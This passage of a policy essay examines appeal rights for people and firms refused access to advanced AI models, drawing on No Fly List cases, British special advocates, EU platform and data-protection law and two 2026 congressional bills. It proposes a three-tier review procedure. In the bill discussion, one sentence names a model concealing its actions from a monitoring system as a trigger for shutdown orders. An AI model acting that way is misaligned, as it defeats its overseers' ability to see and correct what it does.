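Brown told the government to propose its own replacement for the old process, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Latif v. U.S. Department of Justice*. The ACLU, which represented the plaintiffs, recounts in *Kashem et al. v. Barr et al* that in October 2014 officials told seven of the 13 that they were not on the list and gave the other six unclassified summaries of the reasons for listing them.

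Under the revised process, a listed traveller who complains gets a letter confirming that she is on the list. If she asks for more, a second letter identifies the criterion she met and may summarise the evidence. She can then send in anything she thinks relevant. In a second *Opinion and Order* (2016), Brown found that this process satisfied most of the requirements she had set "in principle".

The process helps more when the summary is specific. One plaintiff learned that the government believed he had trained with weapons and fought in Somalia. Another learned only that it had "concerns about the nature and purpose" of his 2010 trip to Yemen. He could explain why he went, but he could not tell which part of the trip had caused concern.

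Judge Raymond Fisher (2019), in *Kashem v. Barr*, nevertheless upheld the process as applied to the four men still in the case. He found that it was sufficient, or that any failings had not affected the outcome, and noted that none of the men had submitted evidence with his reply. He also stressed that the allegations were unproven and that the men disputed them. The ACLU objects that the government still withholds evidence, including some that might help the travellers, and refuses them a live hearing.

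An applicant for access to an AI model might get even less. Brown described two foreign pilots who lost their American licences as security risks and received no factual explanation because the evidence was secret. An appeals court upheld that procedure, partly because it considered their interest in flying foreign aircraft abroad slight compared with the danger. A testing firm that can keep working with weaker tools seems closer to the pilots' position than to that of a citizen who cannot fly home.

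Brown also relied on a case about an Islamic charity in Oregon, in which an appeals court recommended two safeguards: an unclassified summary, and a lawyer with a security clearance who can read the secret file. The court accepted that officials might sometimes have to refuse both. A good summary can explain the concern without revealing the source. For example, officials could tell a firm, "We believe a foreign intelligence service is paying one of your engineers," without releasing the transcript of a phone call. If the firm has only three engineers, though, even that sentence could warn the one taking the money.

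Since 1997, Britain has used security-cleared lawyers, called special advocates, in hearings that are partly closed. A person's own lawyer represents her in the open part. The special advocate reads the secret material, argues for releasing more of it, and challenges it in front of the judge after she and her lawyer have left the room. Once the advocate has seen the material, he normally needs the court's permission to discuss the case with her.

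That last rule is the main weakness. Suppose a secret report places a testing firm's director at a meeting with a foreign agent in Vienna on 3 May. She was in hospital in Leeds that day and has the discharge letter to prove it. The special advocate cannot ask her where she was, because the question would reveal the allegation. He can ask her for a full diary before he opens the file, but he doesn't yet know which year matters. Advocates have also found it hard to get expert evidence on intelligence material. In 2011 most of them told the British government that closed hearings were inherently unfair.

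British courts have only partly fixed this. In *Secretary of State for the Home Department v AF (No 3)* (2009), the House of Lords held that a terrorism suspect living under severe restrictions must be told enough about the allegations to give his special advocate effective instructions. Two years later, in *Home Office v Tariq*, the Supreme Court refused to extend that guarantee to an immigration officer who had lost his security clearance after two relatives were arrested, because it considered losing a clearance less serious than losing one's liberty. A company refused an AI model would be in a position closer to Tariq's, so a British-style system could give it a special advocate without telling it why it was refused.

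### A different reviewer

Before 2015, the Terrorist Screening Center both kept the No Fly List and decided complaints about it. The Center now makes a recommendation to the head of the Transportation Security Administration, who decides, gives reasons as far as security allows, and can send the case back for more information. A second official is now involved, but that official depends heavily on a file the Center assembled.

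The Digital Services Act gives users two ways to challenge a platform's decision. For at least six months after the decision, they can complain to the platform free of charge, and the platform may not rely on software alone to answer. They can also go to an independent dispute body certified by a national regulator. The body normally has 90 days to decide, and the platform bears most of the cost. The platform must engage with the body in good faith but does not have to follow its decision.

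Both reviews change many decisions. By the European Commission's count, platforms reversed about 30% of the decisions that users challenged internally in the Act's first two years. Dispute bodies overturned just over half of the decisions on Facebook, Instagram and TikTok in the cases they closed in the first half of 2025. Users are more likely to challenge bad decisions, so these figures don't measure how often platforms are wrong overall. Dispute bodies also have an incentive to please users, who choose where to take their cases. Still, if an AI developer's reviewers reversed 30% of contested refusals, having no appeal would be hard to defend.

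### A remedy that arrives in time

Better letters came too late to be much of a remedy for the four men in *Kashem*. According to the ACLU (2019), they had been unable to fly for more than nine years when they lost, and none had ever been charged with a crime.

Officials sometimes reverse a refusal without explaining it. Yonas Fikre, an American citizen, alleged that FBI agents at the embassy in Sudan told him he was on the No Fly List and offered to take him off if he became an informant. He sued, and in 2016 the government removed him without saying why, then argued that the case was over. In *FBI v. Fikre* (2024), the Supreme Court unanimously let his lawsuit continue. The government had promised not to relist him based on the information it then had, but this didn't rule out relisting him if he did the same things again. A developer that restores a tester's access without explanation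 likewise leaves her worried that her next application could be refused for the same reasons.

A correction also has to reach everyone who received the mistaken information. By 2014 the Terrorist Screening Center was sharing watchlist information with 22 foreign governments, so deleting an entry in one database was not enough. If a developer learns that a commercial database has merged the penetration tester's record with a fraudster's, the developer should tell the database company and anyone with whom it shared the result. Otherwise she will have to contest the same error with the next developer.

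The Department of Homeland Security has reported that about 98% of people who use its redress programme have no connection to the terrorist watchlist. Many have a name similar to someone else's. An appeals process can settle those complaints with a quick check of a birth date and reserve the full procedure for the rest. AI developers publish no comparable figures, so outsiders cannot tell whether their refusals are mostly sound judgments or mostly the result of minor problems such as a blurred passport photograph.

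### When software refuses

Applicants in Europe, unlike those in the United States, have a right to object to a decision made by software alone if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. This right comes from Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. Exceptions include decisions that are necessary for a contract and those to which the applicant explicitly consented. Even then, the company must let the applicant reach a person, give their side and contest the result.

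A company might try to avoid having to explain a refusal by buying its checks on applicants from someone else. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, argued that it only calculated a score and that the bank made the decision. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the bank relies heavily on it. Without this rule, the agency could disclaim responsibility for the refusal, and the bank could not explain the score.

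In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the same court ruled on what the explanation must contain. A mobile phone company had refused someone a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit check. The court held that the person was entitled to an explanation of how the system had actually used their personal data to reach that result. A complicated formula would not be enough, but an explanation of how different data would have changed the outcome might be. If a company says that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must show the disputed information to a regulator or court, which then decides how much the person may see.

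A self-employed tester in Lyon might apply to an American developer and be refused by its system because an outside firm's software reported that her selfie didn't match her passport. The GDPR covers the developer because it offers its service to people in the EU. Under the SCHUFA ruling, the outside firm's result can count as the decision. She would also have to show that the refusal significantly affected her. Losing a professional tool seems at least as serious as being refused a €10 phone contract, as happened in the Austrian case, though the court there simply assumed that the refusal was significant enough.

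If she succeeds on that point, she can ask whether the photograph, the name or an expired document caused the problem, and ask for a person to review it. That person must be able to change the result. OpenAI's rule that support staff cannot override a verification result would be hard to reconcile with this requirement, unless someone else at the company can override it.

The right protects only individuals, so a testing company could not use it to challenge a refusal made in the company's own name. It also does not apply if a human reviewer genuinely weighs the failed check along with other facts. Even then, the tester could ask for a copy of her personal data and have errors corrected, which would be enough to fix a merged fraud record, but she could not insist on access to the model. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed making automated decisions easier to justify when someone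 is entering into a contract.

### Deadlines and the burden of proof

American law has its own model for licensing speech in *Freedman v. Maryland*, a film censorship case that the judges in *Bernstein* applied to encryption. *Freedman* requires prompt decisions, court review and that the government bear the burden of proof. Mark and Scher expect that if courts treated the licensing of AI models as a restraint on speech, it would have to meet these requirements and also have clear standards. The government has not published any of these protections for applicants to its trusted-partner process.

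Courts might not require the *Freedman* procedure, because a system that regulates the time, place and manner of speech without regard to its content doesn't need it. In *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002), campaigners for legal marijuana challenged the permits that Chicago required for large events in its parks. The Supreme Court upheld the system because officials didn't judge what anyone would say there, but the Court still expected adequate standards and effective court review.

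Mark and Scher think AI rules would fall on both sides of this line, since a test of whether a model will write instructions for a bioweapon depends on what the text contains. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* argues instead that a restriction on dangerous model weights targets what the weights enable, not what they express. If rules for customer lists followed Vagle's precaution of including the protections anyway, a deadline and a written standard would cost little compared with years of litigation over whether the Constitution required them.

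The burden of proof matters more to users than to developers. In *FW/PBS v. Dallas* (1990), three justices said the city didn't have to go to court each time it refused an adult bookshop a licence, because the owner's whole business depended on the licence and this gave the owner a strong reason to sue. A tester who has lost one of several tools has much less reason to sue. Many people in her position will give up if they have to prove that a fraud record isn't theirs, whereas the vetter could ask its database supplier for the court record in a few minutes.

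### Two bills in Congress

Members of Congress introduced two relevant bills on 23 July 2026. Both would give developers ways to contest a government order but offer little to the developers' customers.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) was still in committee in September, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). Section 8 would let the Commerce Secretary restrict a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk", defined by thresholds such as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. The Secretary could apply a restriction to "particular persons or categories of persons", so an order could name a single customer.

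The developer would have strong procedural rights. The Secretary would normally have to give it notice and a chance to fix the problem before issuing an order. If the danger was too urgent for that, he could issue a provisional order at once, but it would expire within 45 days. The developer could request a hearing within 10 days and get a decision within another 30. It would see all the information the Secretary had relied on, and the Secretary would have to show that adequate evidence supported the order. A longer order would need written findings and would expire after 90 days unless he made new findings.

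Two gaps remain even for developers. The Secretary could appoint the hearing officer, who might therefore not be very independent. Courts also normally could not review a provisional order until a final one had replaced it, so an order as brief as the June controls on Anthropic's models could begin and end before any judge considered the evidence.

A customer named in an order would get no notice, no hearing and no access to the evidence. She might be able to sue once the order became final, since the bill doesn't expressly limit court review of final orders to developers. But she would first have to find out about the order. The Secretary would have to publish final orders, with redactions, but not provisional ones.

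The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes section 8 as the only way federal officials could restrict a frontier model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. That could stop officials from avoiding the hearing by sending a private letter, but only if they gave such a risk as their reason. Commerce Secretary Lutnick cited foreign military intelligence in his June letter, which officials could argue is a different ground. An informal request to leave someone off a partner list might also avoid the hearing, because the bill makes unauthorised actions unenforceable, which would have no effect if the developer simply agreed.

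The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would require large AI companies to be able to shut down their systems or suspend particular accounts. A Democrat and a Republican sponsored the bill (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch*, 2026). After certain serious incidents, such as a model concealing its actions from a monitoring system, the Secretary of Homeland Security could order a company to use those powers.

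This bill does a little more for users, because the company would have to tell them about the order, where practicable, and how it might affect them. But it would not have to tell a suspended user why the Secretary had picked her account. Only the company could ask him to reconsider, and it would have to do so within 48 hours. If he did not answer within five days, his silence would count as a refusal. The company could also go to the D.C. Circuit within 60 days. A company worried about fines of up to $20 million a day for disobeying is unlikely to use those 48 hours to contest the suspension of one small account.

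The Center for American Progress wants Congress to require disclosure and court review of any restriction on a model, whatever legal power officials use. It also wants Congress to consider giving itself the power to overrule a restriction. The first two proposals would close a gap that might otherwise leave Lutnick's letter uncovered. A vote in Congress would not help an individual customer who had been refused. A short amendment to either bill would help more, by giving anyone named in an order the right to be notified, to receive an unclassified summary and to take part in the hearing.

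### A procedure with three levels

A vetter could combine the useful parts of these systems and match the effort to the dispute. The time limits below are suggestions.

| Dispute | What the applicant gets | Who decides | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed identity check or someone else's record | The check she failed, and the record behind it once she has proved who she is | A staff member who can override the software | 2 working days |
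| Ordinary refusal | Written reasons under a published criterion, and 30 days to answer | A reviewer who took no part in the refusal | 14 days after her answer |
| Refusal at the highest access tier, or any refusal that officials influenced | A summary of secret evidence and a cleared advocate | An independent panel | 45 days |

The penetration tester would need only the first level, where her passport and the court record would be enough to resolve her case. The Nairobi testing firm whose director shares a name with an arms dealer would also need only the first level, because the vetter would write to the firm as well as to the developer's export lawyer.

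The second-level reviewer should be able to grant less than the applicant asked for. A firm with weak security, for example, might get access for two named engineers on the developer's own servers while it fixes the problem. The reviewer also needs a rule to apply, because if the advocacy group's first reviewer disliked its campaign, a second employee of the same company may dislike it just as much. The second reviewer can hold the first to a commitment to disregard lawful political views only if the developer has published one.

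The panel might consist of a security engineer, a retired judge and someone with intelligence experience, all serving fixed terms so that neither the developer nor the White House could remove them over one decision. They would see the whole file, including every message in which an official discussed the applicant, and developers would have to log phone calls too. The plaintiffs in *Murthy* lost because they could not connect a particular official to a particular decision, and this record would help the advocacy group do that. The panel could also check how the vetter had treated similar applicants with opposing politics, which no applicant can do alone.

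Companies could set up the first two levels now. The third needs the government, because only officials can give panel members access to classified material. Letting the panel overrule officials would probably also require a statute. Without one, the panel could recommend outcomes and publish how often officials ignored its recommendations. This would be weaker, but still more than applicants have now.

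### Gaming, leaks, cost and delay

A vetter can limit what attackers learn from refusal letters by disclosing the fact that counted against an applicant but not how it detected that fact. Suppose the vetter tells a criminal front company that it could not establish who pays for the company's account. The company learns that payment matters, which it could have guessed, but not that its card number matched three banned accounts. An honest firm that gets the same letter can respond with a bank statement.

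Some reasons for refusal would reveal the vetting method however carefully the vetter worded them. The Digital Services Act excuses platforms from giving reasons to senders of deceptive bulk advertising, and an AI vetter could have a similar exception for strong evidence of fraud. A second reviewer should be required to confirm that evidence, and the vetter should publish how often it uses the exception. Otherwise a busy office might avoid giving reasons by labelling difficult applicants as suspected frauds. Applicants would find it harder to probe the system by trial and error if each had only one appeal and could reapply only when something had changed.

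Refusal letters can also go to the wrong person. If someone applies with a stolen passport, a detailed explanation would tell the thief what the vetter knows about the victim. The vetter should therefore say only which check failed until the applicant has proved her identity, perhaps on a video call. Even then, an applicant who was mistaken for a fraudster doesn't need the fraudster's address to show that she is someone else.

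Secret evidence carries a bigger risk, since every panel member and advocate who sees it could reveal it. A small permanent panel that reads files in a government building is safer than a new panel for each case. Officials may still have a source too sensitive to show even to cleared outsiders. They could then refuse the applicant on the authority of a cabinet secretary who has read the file, much as the Defense Department does when it refuses a clearance on evidence the applicant cannot examine.

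The staffing needed for ordinary appeals looks manageable. In the invented example, a screen refuses about 2,000 of 100,000 applicants. If half of those refused ask for a second review and each review takes two hours, the work would occupy roughly one full-time employee for a year (2,000 hours). If each takes ten hours, the vetter would need about five employees. The panel would be much more expensive per case. At an assumed $15,000 each, 40 cases would cost $600,000, which large developers could share without much trouble.

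Delay is harder to fix. Anthropic expected competitors to match Mythos within six to twelve months, so a 45-day panel case would take up between an eighth and a quarter of that period. The rules also need to say what happens when the office misses a deadline. If the application were then approved automatically, attackers could flood the office with applications so that some were approved without review. If it were refused, as it would be under the Kill Switch Act, reviewers could let the deadline pass and never have to explain the refusal. A safer rule would give an applicant whose decision is late access to the next tier down, or supervised access limited to their own systems, and count the missed deadline in the published figures.

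Some users can't wait even two days. A hospital that loses access during a cyberattack needs the model that night, and no panel will meet in time. The developer could keep a duty officer on call who can restore limited access for 48 hours while staff monitor how the hospital uses the model. If officials ordered the cut-off, the duty officer would need their permission, so the officials should also have someone on call.
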